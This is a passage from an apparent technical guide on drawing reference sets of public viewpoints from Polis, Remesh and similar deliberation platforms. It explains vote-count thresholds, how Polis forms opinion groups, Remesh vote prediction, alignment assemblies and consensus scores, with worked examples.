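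They proved that a plan fixed before voting starts cannot meet this standard in practice. For some list lengths, the number of participants it needs in the worst case grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements. At that rate, doubling the statements multiplies the requirement by 2,048. An adaptive method, which uses earlier votes to decide what to show next, needs a number of participants that grows only slightly faster than the number of statements. It keeps a provisional list, shows new participants that list along with some other statements, and swaps in one of the others when that would improve representation.

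They simulated this on 13 Polis datasets, with 20 votes per participant and lists of five, seven or ten statements. Their best adaptive method met a strict test of representation in 83% of cases and came within a quarter of it in the rest. Choosing the statements with the most agreement failed the same test in 38% of cases, even with every vote available. They had to fill in missing votes with a statistical model, and real votes may be less orderly than the model's.

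Polis's routing is also adaptive, but it is designed for other goals, so the guarantee does not apply to it. Halpern and colleagues suggest that each method could be used to select some of the statements a participant sees. They also warn that the guarantee fails for statements submitted too late to collect enough votes, and recommend a submission deadline.

*Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues, 2025) studies how to choose a list of statements so that as many participants as possible agree with at least one, which is closer to the goal of a reference set. Adaptive methods need far fewer votes for this goal too. A fixed plan needs a number of votes that grows with the square of the number of statements. In Polis data, the number of statements tends to grow with the number of participants, so a fixed plan saves nothing over asking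 every participant about every statement.

The alternative is to ask fewer people about every statement. *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals* (Kehne, 2026) shows that the number of randomly drawn voters needed then depends mainly on the length of the final list and only weakly on the number of candidate statements. In the worst case, the number needed is between roughly the third and fourth power of the list's length, so long lists require many more voters, though fewer were enough with real preferences. This supports a second round in which a panel votes on a short set of statements, because each person must be able to finish the set.

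### How many votes are enough

Conveners can use ordinary sampling error to estimate a rough minimum number of votes, which none of these results provides. With ten votes from an opinion group, the margin of error on the group's agreement rate can reach about 31 percentage points, so they can identify a strong majority, such as nine out of ten, but little else. With 30 votes, the margin is at most about 18 points. A sensible rule is to require ten votes from a group before calling a statement supported or rejected by that group, and at least 30 before publishing a percentage.

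The total number of votes a statement needs then depends on the size of the smallest group the tester cares about. The figures below are for a group whose members vote as often as everyone else.

| Group's share of participants | Total votes to expect 10 from the group | Total votes to expect 30 from the group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 60 |
| 25% | 40 | 120 |
| 10% | 100 | 300 |
| 5% | 200 | 600 |

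The median conversation in Gelauff's collection had 79 votes per statement, which is enough to expect ten from any group that makes up at least 13% of the participants. Getting ten votes from a smaller group requires more participants or fewer statements. These minimums are also optimistic, because the people who saw a statement are not a random sample of their group.

Conveners should check the vote counts for each statement and group while voting is still open. They can then stop accepting new statements, invite more people from a group with few participants, or re-enter a statement that has received few votes as a priority seed, although its count will restart at zero. Once voting has closed, a tester should mark any statement with fewer than ten votes from people other than its author as unmeasured. The statement may still express a viewpoint that belongs in the reference set, but the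 tester will need evidence from outside the conversation that people hold it.

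## Sorting participants into opinion groups

Polis's group-informed consensus score and its lists of group-representative statements both depend on how the software sorts participants into opinion groups, so a tester should check the groups before using the score or the lists. The software recalculates the groups in the background while people vote, using a method that Small and colleagues published in 2021.

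### The calculation on a small example

Suppose six people vote on four statements: that gun laws should be stricter, that the government should ban assault weapons, that people should be free to carry guns in public, and that the state should buy guns from owners who want to sell. Cleo and Finn each do not vote on one of the statements. The last column shows the position that Polis's method would assign to each person.

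| | Stricter laws | Assault-weapons ban | Carrying in public | Buyback | Position on the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | (1.73, 0.58) |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | (1.73, −1.36) |
| Cleo | 1 | | −1 | 1 | (1.24, 0.90) |
| Dan | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | (−1.73, 0.58) |
| Eve | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | (−1.73, −1.36) |
| Finn | −1 | −1 | | 1 | (−1.24, 0.90) |

According to Gelauff, the software groups only people who have cast at least seven votes or have at some point voted on every statement, because people with few votes pile up in the middle of the map. It relaxes this rule for very small conversations, so all six people stay in. The Computational Democracy Project's *Minimum Voting Threshold* calls seven a "magic number" and says that the threshold is sometimes stricter and that analysts can change it. The threshold can exclude many people, because short visits are common. Their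 votes stay in the data, but they belong to no group.

The next steps need a number in every cell, so the software fills each gap with the average of other people's votes on that statement. On the assault-weapons ban, two of the other five people agreed and three disagreed, which gives −0.2. The software therefore treats Cleo as leaning slightly against the ban, even though Ana, who voted the same way as Cleo on everything else, supports it.

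Polis then uses principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce the four columns to two. PCA finds the direction along which participants differ most, and then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining difference. In the example, the first direction combines the first three statements and accounts for 68% of the variation. The second consists almost entirely of the buyback statement and accounts for another 27%, so a map of these six people leaves out only about 5%. Maps of real conversations leave out much more. In the Uber conversation, the two directions captured 22% and 6.2% of the variation, so the map left out over 70%.

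Filling gaps with averages pulls people who voted less towards the centre of the map. To correct for this, Polis multiplies each person's position by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that person voted on. Cleo voted on three of the four statements, so her factor of 1.15 moves her from 1.07 to 1.24 on the first axis. For someone with seven votes in a conversation of 208 statements, the factor would be about 5.5, and a single vote could move them a long way. Small and colleagues acknowledge that routing violates the correction's assumptions, because people tend to see the most divisive statements first. They also found a bug that counted rejected statements as voted on, which nearly eliminated the correction in heavily moderated conversations.

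The software groups the participants on the map with k-means, which requires the number of groups, K, to be set in advance. K-means places K centres on the map, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Polis first uses k-means to make up to 100 small clusters, mainly so that the display has less data to load, then uses it again to combine these clusters into opinion groups.

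Polis chooses K by comparing silhouette scores. A person's score is high if they are much closer to their own group than to the nearest other group, and the average over everyone is at most 1. In the example, the average is 0.53 for two groups, 0.48 for three, 0.48 for four and 0.24 for five. Polis therefore chooses two groups, with Ana, Ben and Cleo in one and Dan, Eve and Finn in the other. The score is only slightly lower for four groups, which would separate Ben and Eve from the rest because they oppose the buyback.

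During a live conversation, the best number of groups can change from one calculation to the next, so Polis switches to a new number only after it has come out best four times in a row.

### How the software limits the result

Polis always tries at least two groups. The most it will try is

maximum K = min(5, 2 + ⌊n/12⌋)

where n is the number of small clusters from the first stage. A conversation needs 36 of these before the software will try five groups. All the conversations that Gelauff analysed were large enough.

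Polis always sorts participants into at least two groups, even if nearly everyone agrees. Gelauff compared the number of groups in the exports with the number the same method produces when run from scratch on the final votes.

| Share of conversations with | Two groups | Three groups | Four groups | Five groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by Polis (114 conversations) | 74.6% | 17.5% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
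| Recomputed from the final votes (112 conversations) | 62.5% | 13.4% | 13.4% | 10.7% |

The number of groups changed in 42 of the 112 conversations, rising in 33 and falling in nine. The 12 conversations with five groups might have had more if the method had been able to try six.

These differences arise because Polis starts each calculation from the result of the previous one. This saves computing time and keeps the map steady while people watch it, but k-means can produce different groups depending on where its centres start. Groups that formed around the first hundred voters can therefore affect the grouping of the next thousand. The four-in-a-row rule also delays changes in the number of groups, so a number that becomes the best just before voting closes may never appear in the report. Chance plays little part. When Gelauff repeated the calculation from six random starting points in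 each of 180 conversations, the groups were identical in 97.8% of cases.

Gelauff also tried to reproduce the exported groups and could not. The export contains only the final state, not the earlier results or when the software calculated them, and the code had several bugs. Gelauff does not claim that the recomputed groups are more accurate, but for a reference set they have the advantage that others can repeat the calculation and get the same result.

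The software version also matters. *Deep analysis of Python-Clojure discrepancies and fix plan*, a set of notes in the Polis code repository, compares the original engine with a newer one in Python. When the developers wrote the notes, the new engine lacked the four-in-a-row rule, so the two engines could produce different numbers of groups from the same votes.

### Opinion groups and viewpoints

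An opinion group is a set of people who vote similarly across many statements, whereas a viewpoint is a position on one question. In the example, suppose the test question is whether the state should buy back guns. Ben and Eve, who are in opposite groups, both say no, while the other two members of each group say yes. A tester who took each group's majority position would list support for the buyback twice and miss the opposition.

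Similarly, in the Uber conversation, the second direction on the map mostly reflected attitudes to regulation, which had little to do with whether people liked Uber. Small and colleagues suggest, from looking at the map, that the participants most opposed to regulation tended to be either firmly for Uber or firmly against it. If so, the pro-Uber and anti-Uber groups both included people who wanted less regulation, which neither group's label would show.

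Groups can also form around things that are not opinions. Several of the statements that best characterised the pro-Uber group described experiences, such as using Uber abroad or riding at surge prices. These help explain who was in the group, but a model could not be expected to include them in an answer about policy. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) lists as an open problem how software should tell deep political divides from harmless ones, such as the one between librarians and people who like fishing.

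A group's size is not a reliable measure of how many people hold a viewpoint. Ana's and Dan's groups each contain half the participants, but they split two to one on the buyback. Weighted coverage needs the share of people who hold the viewpoint, which comes from the votes on the statement itself.

Polis's limit of five groups is another reason not to equate groups with viewpoints. The gun-control question that Poole-Dayan and colleagues used had six viewpoints, more than Polis could report even if each had its own group. Gelauff points out that official reports, newspapers and researchers often lead with the number of groups as a finding about the public. That number often changes when the groups are recomputed, so a Polis report alone is weak evidence that the public falls into two camps.

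Groups still help testers find positions that a smaller set of people shares and that would be easy to miss in an overall ranking.

### Other ways to group the votes

The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* says there is no one right way to detect groups. It describes k-means as old and very limited in the patterns it can find, but predictable and easy to interpret. These two strengths are good reasons to use it for a live map, but a tester working on a finished conversation has time to try other methods.

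#### Leaving gaps unfilled

Grossi objects that filling in votes attributes attitudes to people who never expressed them. One way to avoid this is to compare two people only on statements both voted on. This works when most people finish the set. If the platform showed statements at random, two people would have about 13 in common in the median exhaustible conversation but only three or four in the median open-ended one, which is too few to tell whether they think alike.

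Another option is a latent-factor model, which *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes as a common solution. The model gives each person and each statement a few numbers, adjusts them to match the observed votes as closely as possible, and can then estimate the missing votes. It would probably predict that Cleo supports the assault-weapons ban, because Ana and Ben do. This is a better guess than −0.2, and a tester can use it to place Cleo on the map, but should not count it as a vote when calculating how many people support the ban.

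#### Using a different map

Grossi notes that PCA was not designed for yes-or-no data. With Polis's coding, it also treats a pass as halfway between agreeing and disagreeing. Two dimensions may also be too few. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) studies Community Notes, the system on X in which users rate each other's fact-checks, and argues that the number of dimensions should come from the data. It cites work on legislatures showing that a single dimension can fit the votes well when parties are strongly polarised, even if members disagree about several underlying issues. Polis's routing could have a similar effect, because it favours statements that separate people along the directions Polis has already found.

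Adding a third or fourth dimension is the simplest change. *Red Dwarf*, an open-source Python package that repeats the Polis calculation from raw votes, also offers two alternatives to PCA, PaCMAP and LocalMAP. These mainly keep similar people close together, so they may reveal small groups that PCA hides. But their axes have no direct meaning, and the distance between two groups on the map is a poor measure of how much they disagree.

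#### Allowing more groups

Raising Polis's limit of five groups takes almost no extra effort and can separate small groups that Polis merges, but k-means will produce ten groups if set to ten, even if the participants don't form ten distinct groups. Poole-Dayan and colleagues adapted the Polis method for their benchmark, and *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) applies that version to simulated lawmakers.

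Other clustering methods use different criteria for a good group. Yang and Bachmann found k-means unsuitable for assigning people to discussion groups because it often makes uneven groups or excludes outliers, so they developed radial clustering. A tester has no reason to want even groups, though they make sense for a discussion, because opinions don't all have the same number of supporters. Grossi's concern that k-means can leave some people far from the centre of their own group is more relevant to testing. "Fair" clustering methods try to prevent that, which should help people with unusual combinations of views.

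#### Overlapping groups and continuous positions

Some methods estimate how likely people are to belong to the same group instead of assigning each person to one. *Graphical model-based clustering of categorical data* (2026) does this for every pair of members of the US Congress, using their votes on 16 issues. It treats votes as categories, so a pass doesn't have to count as halfway between agreeing and disagreeing. It found subgroups within the parties that differed from the party average on a few issues. Someone like Ben, who sides with one group on most things but not all, fits this kind of model better. But a Polis matrix has far more gaps than a record of 16 votes, so the probabilities would be less certain.

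Opinion mapping can also be done without groups. *Technical Onboarding*, a guide for people who build tools like Polis, lists clustering as an optional step after the map. Community Notes places people along a continuum, and Ovadya and Thorburn treat the choice between a continuum and Polis's groups as an open question. A continuum avoids putting two people who differ by one vote into different groups. But testers need groups if they want to select statements group by group, and readers understand "most people in this group agreed" more easily than a coordinate.

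A sensible starting point is therefore PCA and k-means with a higher limit on the number of groups, using the other methods as checks.

### A procedure for checking the groups

Before calculating anything, the tester should find out how the file codes votes. Polis's database stores agree as −1 and disagree as +1, but the export reverses these signs. A sign error is hard to notice because reversing every vote mirrors the map but leaves the groups the same, so each group appears to support the statements it rejects. The tester can check the coding by counting the +1 votes on one statement and comparing the total with the number of agrees in the export's list of statements.

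1. **Clean the votes.** Delete the automatic agree votes that Polis records for authors, including the convener. Leave out statements about the participant, including any that the convener forgot to mark as such. Then decide what to do with rejected statements, which Polis ignores when it forms groups but leaves in the export. Gelauff found 180,944 votes on them, 89% from people other than the author. A tester can keep a rejected statement that expresses a real position and has enough votes. Remove the others entirely, because a column of zeros can look like a column of passes. Apply the seven-vote rule after these deletions.

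2. **Recluster the final votes.** Red Dwarf can load a conversation from its web address and run the standard calculation. Record the version and settings, so that others can repeat it.

3. **Check that there is more than one group.** Shuffle the votes on each statement among the people who voted on it, recluster, and repeat this a hundred times. Shuffling keeps each statement's level of support but removes any connection between statements. If the real silhouette score is no higher than most of the shuffled ones, the data give no good reason to divide the participants. A higher score shows that people's votes hang together, although they may still lie along a continuum.

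4. **Vary the settings.** The table suggests a range. Polis Community's *API Reference* documents how to change several of them in Red Dwarf.

| Setting | Polis | Also try |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum votes per participant | 7 | 5, 10 and 15 |
| Missing votes | Average for the statement | Latent-factor estimates |
| Map | PCA, two dimensions | PCA with three to five dimensions, PaCMAP |
| Number of groups | 2 to 5 | 2 to 10 |
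| Starting point | Previous result | 20 random starts |
| Data | All participants and statements | Random samples of 90% of each |

5. **Keep the groups that persist.** For each number of groups, calculate how often each pair of participants ends up in the same group across the runs that include both. A reasonable rule is to keep a group if its members are together in at least 80% of those runs. If several numbers of groups pass, use the largest. An unnecessary split costs the tester some extra reading, while merging two groups can hide a viewpoint.

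The tester should leave participants who keep moving between groups in the data without assigning them to one. These participants may hold a combination of views that no group shares, so the tester should read the statements they wrote and the ones they supported.

A group can also persist across settings because votes are missing. Every run uses the same votes, so if most people were never shown a statement, changing the settings will not reveal what they thought of it.

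In the six-person example, the two main groups remain when any one statement is removed. The split that separates Ben and Eve disappears without the buyback statement, so that split would fail the check. Opposition to the buyback still belongs in the reference set because two of the six people hold that view.

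## Remesh and the alignment assemblies

Polis groups participants by how they vote. Remesh, a commercial platform, usually compares groups that the organisers chose before anyone voted, such as countries, age bands or political parties. Remesh also asks every participant to write a response, which helps a tester who is collecting viewpoints, but a model predicts most of the votes behind a Remesh percentage.

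### A Remesh session

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes a session as an exchange between a moderator and a group. Participants answer demographic questions as they join. The moderator then sends them messages, polls and open questions from a prepared guide. One open question was how an AI assistant should handle requests for vaccine information when there is no medical consensus. Each participant types an answer, votes on whether they agree with some of the other answers, and chooses the answer they prefer from each of several pairs.

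In a live session, everyone does this at once, and each open question takes a few minutes. Participants then see what share of the group agrees with their answer, and the moderator can add a question if something unexpected comes up. People can also take part in their own time, voting on earlier participants' answers. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) reports that a session usually has about ten open questions and lasts 15 to 60 minutes. It also reports that the United Nations has run more than 60 such dialogues, including in Yemen, Iraq and Haiti.

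Participants answer before they see anyone else's answer, so the convener's seed statements cannot steer them, though background material still can. The 2023 sessions began by teaching participants about the issue, which makes sense for people drafting a policy. A tester who wants the views people already hold should ask the question before showing them the material.

A much larger share of participants write text on Remesh than on Polis, where around 90% write nothing. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) lists a public Remesh dataset on the right to assemble, in which 307 participants wrote 1,296 answers, or about four each.

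### Predicting the missing votes

Participants write so many answers that each one gets few votes. The right-to-assemble dataset has 7,547 agree and disagree votes, about 25 per participant but only six per answer. These votes fill 1.9% of the vote matrix, and Remesh predicts the rest.

Bilich, Masood and colleagues (2023), in *Faster Peace via Inclusivity*, describe an early version of the model. It treats both kinds of vote as evidence of how much each person likes each answer:

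chance that person i agrees with answer j = σ(mᵢⱼ + bᵢ)

chance that person i prefers answer j to answer k = σ(mᵢⱼ − mᵢₖ)

Here m is how much the person likes the answer, b is how readily they agree with answers in general, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The second formula has no b, because someone who agrees with everything still has to choose one of the two. Fitting the model means finding values of m that match the votes, assuming that a few underlying patterns explain most opinions.

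This version knows nothing about what the answers say. Konya, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment*, added a language model in a system called STUMP. In the simplified form that Lequeu and colleagues tested, the prediction is:

chance that person i agrees with answer j = σ(uᵢ · Weⱼ)

The language model turns the text of each answer into e, a long list of numbers. The system learns W, which reduces that list to a shorter one, and u, a matching list of numbers for each person. It can therefore use votes on answers with similar text to predict votes on an answer that hardly anyone has seen. Konya and colleagues found that the number of votes needed from each participant stayed constant as the numbers of participants and answers grew.

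Similar text can express opposite views, though. "Stricter laws would reduce shootings" and "Stricter laws would not reduce shootings" differ by one word. If the language model gives them similar numbers, the system may predict that the same people support both.

### How accurate the predictions are

Bilich and colleagues tested their model on 110 crowdworkers, who answered questions about their free time, politics and working conditions. They hid some of the agreement votes and had the model predict them. Accuracy rose with the number of votes per person, counting both agreement votes and pair choices, and levelled off at about 70–80% after around 15 votes each. They calculated a margin of ±1.5 percentage points (one standard deviation) for the share of the whole group that agreed with an answer. This margin is the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, so it would be too small if the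 model's assumptions were wrong.

An accuracy of 75% may also be less impressive than it sounds. If three quarters of all votes are agrees, a program that predicts "agree" every time is right 75% of the time. Lequeu and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on agree and disagree votes and would give the same program a score of 50%.

Predictions of individual votes can be mostly correct and still miss a minority view. Suppose 10 out of 100 participants agree with an answer and a model predicts that nobody does. The model is right about 90 people, but the answer appears to have no support.

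Lequeu and colleagues looked for this kind of damage in 14 consultations from Polis, Remesh and the French platform Make.org. They hid 15% of the votes and compared several methods of predicting them, including STUMP. Balanced accuracy was a poor guide to whether a method preserved the overall pattern of opinion. The method with the highest balanced accuracy ranked fifth or sixth on their measures of distortion.

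One of these measures checks whether each statement's approval rate after prediction is statistically plausible given the votes people cast. A sound method should pass for about 95% of statements, but no method did so in any consultation. Another measure takes the largest error in any group's approval rate for each statement and averages these errors over all statements. The best result was 21.7 percentage points, enough to turn a group's majority into a minority.

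Some of that error is probably noise. The second measure relies on hidden votes, and two of the three consultations it covers are Remesh datasets that had only about six votes per answer before any were hidden. Lequeu and colleagues also left out pair choices and one component of STUMP, so Remesh's own system may do better than the version they tested. STUMP gave the best compromise between accuracy and distortion in their tests. However, giving the methods more votes per participant improved balanced accuracy but did not make the approval rates more plausible, so more voting alone may not solve the problem.

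Predicted votes are good enough for choosing which answers to read first, but not for choosing which viewpoints to drop or for estimating the population shares used in weighted coverage. For those two purposes, people need to vote on a short list, as they did in a 2024 project with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Konya and colleagues used predicted votes to find answers with support on all sides, then had a language model turn them into a small set of statements. The participants voted on those statements, and at least 84% on every side agreed with each one. The project sought common ground, but the same final vote would work for a list that includes disagreements.

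### Segments fixed in advance

Remesh reports what percentage of each segment agrees with each answer. Segments are easier to explain than Polis groups, because readers know what "people over 55" means. They also help testers find out whose views are missing.

The percentages can look more reliable than they are. On the results screen for the vaccine question, 46% of the youngest age band and 62% of the oldest agreed with an answer in favor of providing only information from the American Medical Association. The whole project collected about 20 votes per answer, counting both kinds of vote. At that rate, each of these age bands, with just over 80 people, would have cast about six votes on that answer, so most of the 16-point gap could come from the model's estimates.

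Results broken down by segment also hide views that are spread evenly across segments. If 12% of every age band and every party want the government to leave AI alone, no column stands out. Polis might put these people in their own group if they also vote alike on other statements. A tester could look for such groups in Remesh data, but Lequeu and colleagues found that the groups in the cast votes mostly did not reappear in the predicted votes. The best prediction method averaged 22.9 on a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 100 means identical groups. The original groups may also have been unreliable, because they were based on so few votes.

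One Remesh output comes close to a reference set. For each question, Remesh selects a few answers so that every participant prefers at least one of them to nearly all the other answers. The selection can include a minority's answer that no segment gives majority support. But it depends on predicted preferences, so a tester should use it as a starting point and read the remaining answers for anything it missed.

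### The alignment assemblies

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit founded in 2023, uses the name "alignment assemblies" for exercises that bring public opinion into decisions about AI. These exercises use different methods. The table lists the best-known assemblies and CIP's later Global Dialogues.

| Exercise | Subject | Tool | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| With OpenAI, June 2023 | Which risks matter most in making AI safe | All Our Ideas | 1,000 Americans |
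| With Anthropic, 2023 | How a chatbot should behave | Polis | About 1,000 Americans |
| Taiwan, 2023 | The needs and risks that AI brings | Polis and facilitated discussion | People online and at meetings in Taipei and Tainan |
| Taiwan, March 2024 | How to use AI against false information | Stanford's Online Deliberation Platform | 447 citizens |
| Global Dialogues, 2025 | Hopes, fears and experiences with AI | Remesh | Over 10,000 people in more than 70 countries |

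In the first exercise, with OpenAI, participants ranked endings to a sentence about making AI safe for the public and submitted their own, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*. The exercise used neither Polis nor Remesh. Participants wrote 44 of the 136 statements in the final pool, including all of the top five. OpenAI agreed to consider the results and respond to them. Andresen (2023) explains in *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* that the aim was a ranked list of risks to inform model tests and release decisions.

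The exercise with Anthropic produced the principles for Collective Constitutional AI.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs held four alignment assemblies, each with a different method, according to Tang, the minister at the time. *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes small groups discussing a set of policy options at the 2024 assembly. The assembly was not a Polis exercise, despite Taiwan's history with the platform. Participants considered proposals prepared before they met, according to the Participedia entry, so it is a better source of arguments about known options than of new positions. The ministry planned to follow the assembly with a meeting on whether AI evaluations matched what society expects.

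#### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) built Global Dialogues with Remesh and Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. Zarinah Agnew, CIP's research director, writes that rounds take place every two months. CIP's *Democracy and AI* reports six dialogues with over 10,000 participants in 2025. But CIP has put one round at about 1,000 people, and six rounds of that size would total only 6,000. Anyone who uses the data should therefore count the participants in each round.

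The Collective Intelligence Project promises in its *Global Dialogues Challenge* that the dataset will always be open, which makes it an obvious place to look for views about AI from outside the United States. But many of the headline results come from closed questions. For example, 28% agreed that an AI system should override rules or authorities if it calculates a better outcome. A tester learns from this how many people hold one position, but nothing about the other positions.

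The open answers also need sorting, because some describe experiences rather than positions on an issue, like the stories about riding in Ubers. For example, Agnew quotes replies to a question about what made an AI seem conscious or emotionally aware. 49 participants agreed with one of these replies, "It started slowly changing its tone".

CIP also uses the data to check how well language models predict what particular demographic segments think, which differs from checking whether one answer represents the range of views. This check can be circular if a segment's percentage includes votes that Remesh predicted with the help of a language model, because the tester is then partly comparing one model with another. It is safer to compare a model's predictions with only the votes people cast.

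A separate CIP exercise in 2025 brought together about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives to define political bias in AI. It produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging answers. The prompts could serve as test questions, but a tester would still need a list of views for each one, because the criteria concern how a model should answer.

For 2026, CIP planned to expand into more countries, follow the same people over time and publish an annual index of trust in AI.

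#### OpenAI's own public-input work

In 2023, OpenAI also chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to develop ways for the public to help govern AI, according to its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). The programme included the Remesh policy project and *Recursive Public*, in which Chatham House, vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute used Polis to ask around 1,000 people about their priorities for governing AI.

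OpenAI later asked for opinions on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. According to Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment*, a summary of the company's account, OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, compared their responses with the document and found broad agreement. Such a comparison can reveal where the public disagrees with OpenAI, but it is less useful for finding positions on gun control or drug policy because the survey covered model behavior.

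### Comparing the tools as sources of viewpoints

Polis statements must make sense on their own within 140 characters. Remesh answers can be longer and often give a reason, which helps a tester understand the position. But many make no sense without the question. One answer about vaccines begins "It should simply state that", where "that" refers to the lack of medical consensus. Testers should store the question with each answer and rewrite the answer as a full sentence before anyone votes on it elsewhere. Reasons also make votes harder to interpret, since a person may accept the position but reject the reason.

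The biggest difference is in how many votes each answer gets. The table uses Lequeu and colleagues' figures.

| Consultation | Tool | Participants | Answers or statements | Votes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US campus protests | Remesh | 309 | 1,020 | 6 |
| Klimarat, energy | Polis | 1,756 | 1,039 | 128 |
| Bowling Green | Polis | 2,031 | 896 | 252 |
| Future of Europe | Make.org | 54,421 | 4,366 | 204 |
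| German tax debate | Make.org | 1,050 | 25 | 648 |

Remesh answers did somewhat better in the crowdworker test, with about 11 agreement votes each, but that is barely enough to judge support in the whole group. The German tax debate comes closest to what a tester needs to estimate population shares. It had only 25 statements, so participants could vote on most of them, and the data include participants' age, gender, place of residence and politics.

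Unlike Polis, Remesh is not open source. But some Remesh data are public, including data from the policy project, and Lequeu and colleagues have published their code. This lets a tester repeat the predictions with other methods.

All these tools support more than one language except deliberation.io, a newer open-source platform whose developers list multilingual support as a future goal. The peacebuilding project let people take part in their native languages. Make.org's consultation on Europe covered 22 languages, and Lequeu and colleagues found that the quality of predicted votes varied by language. Small language communities may therefore need more real votes.

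Recruiting participants is likely to be a large part of the cost with any tool, and running Polis on a free server doesn't reduce that part. For each of their three policies, Konya and colleagues needed 1,500 to 1,600 people, spread over three dialogues. They spent between $9,544 and $12,000 on participants per policy, or about $6 to $8 per person. A tester who only wants to collect answers could begin with one dialogue of 250 to 300 people.

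With deliberation.io, an organiser can collect written answers, have people vote on them much as they would on Remesh, and export the results as a spreadsheet. In *DELIBERATION.IO*, Pei, Enríquez and colleagues describe an optional AI dialogue that asks participants questions about their opinions. In an experiment, the dialogue made people's arguments more thoughtful but also affected the positions they reported, so a tester should collect answers before the dialogue or omit it.

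For most reference sets, an open question on Remesh or deliberation.io is a good way to collect answers before a recruited panel votes on a short list in Polis. All Our Ideas is useful mainly when the test question is about priorities.

| Need | Best choice | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Many positions in people's own words, with reasons | Remesh | Answers that depend on the question; few votes on each |
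| The same, with open code | deliberation.io | No multilingual support yet; leave out the AI dialogue |
| Reliable support figures for a known list | Polis with 30 to 40 statements and a recruited panel | Positions missing from the list |
| Groups that nobody thought of in advance | Polis | The limit of five groups; statements with few votes |
| Differences between countries, ages or parties | Remesh to collect answers, then a panel vote | Segment percentages that rest on predicted votes |
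| Existing data in many languages | Make.org's consultation on Europe | Uneven predictions between languages |
| Existing views about AI from many countries | Global Dialogues | Closed questions; experiences mixed with positions |
| A ranking of priorities | All Our Ideas | No figure for how many people hold each view |

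## Scoring statements for consensus, bridging and division

A finished conversation can contain hundreds of statements, so platforms rank them. Each ranking uses a score that turns the votes on a statement into a single number. A statement can come first on one score and last on another, so readers of a list of "top statements" need to know which score produced it.

### A conversation about a car charge

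Suppose a city is considering a daily charge for driving in the centre and asks 100 residents what to do about traffic there. The software finds three opinion groups. The 60 people in group A mostly want the charge, the 30 in group B mostly oppose it, and the 10 in group C would rather ban cars altogether. Everyone votes on all seven statements and nobody passes. The table gives the share of each group that agrees with each statement.

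| Statement | A (60 people) | B (30 people) | C (10 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1. Run more buses | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| S2. Start the charge within a year | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| S3. The charge punishes people who must drive | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| S4. Ban cars instead | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| S5. Publish the revenue | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| S6. Exempt disabled people | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
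| S7. A charge is the fairest way to cut traffic | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The next table gives each statement's scores before smoothing. The last column shows the highest ratio of agreement in one group to agreement among everyone else, along with the group that has it.

| | Overall agreement | Group-informed consensus | Minimum agreement | Polarization index | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
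| S1 | 0.86 | 0.576 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 1.1 (A) |
| S2 | 0.56 | 0.017 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 6.8 (A) |
| S3 | 0.40 | 0.054 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 4.8 (B) |
| S4 | 0.24 | 0.018 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 5.4 (C) |
| S5 | 0.93 | 0.770 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 1.1 (A) |
| S6 | 0.85 | 0.536 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.1 (B) |
| S7 | 0.55 | 0.016 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 4.6 (A) |

### Overall agreement

overall agreement = agrees ÷ all votes on the statement

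This score is easy to explain and estimates how many participants support a statement, but it doesn't show which groups they come from. S2 and S7 both have majority support, although at least 80% of group B and 80% of group C reject them. Group A is large enough to produce a majority almost by itself.

A ranking by agreement can also include several statements that make the same point. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026), an article in linguistic anthropology, lists the ten statements from the Bowling Green conversation with the highest ratio of agree to disagree votes. Five of them ask for better or cheaper cable or internet service. The software scores each statement separately, so it doesn't limit how many of the top statements make the same complaint.

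The list also shows that popular statements need not be bland. For example, 143 people supported and four opposed a complaint that too many developers with a financial interest "are calling the shots".

### Group-informed consensus

Polis keeps a large group from dominating by calculating agreement within each group and multiplying the results:

group-informed consensus = P(agree | A) × P(agree | B) × P(agree | C)

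P(agree | A) is the chance that a random member of group A agrees. S1 scores 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.576. S2 scores 0.85 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.017, even though most residents want the charge within a year.

According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, the score should counter the "tyranny of the majority", and opposition from one small group can keep a statement from scoring well. Suppose 57 people in A, 27 in B and two in C agree with an eighth statement, which calls for park-and-ride car parks outside the city. That is 86% of residents, the same as for more buses. But because most of group C objects, the statement's consensus score is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.171, less than a third of the score for S1.

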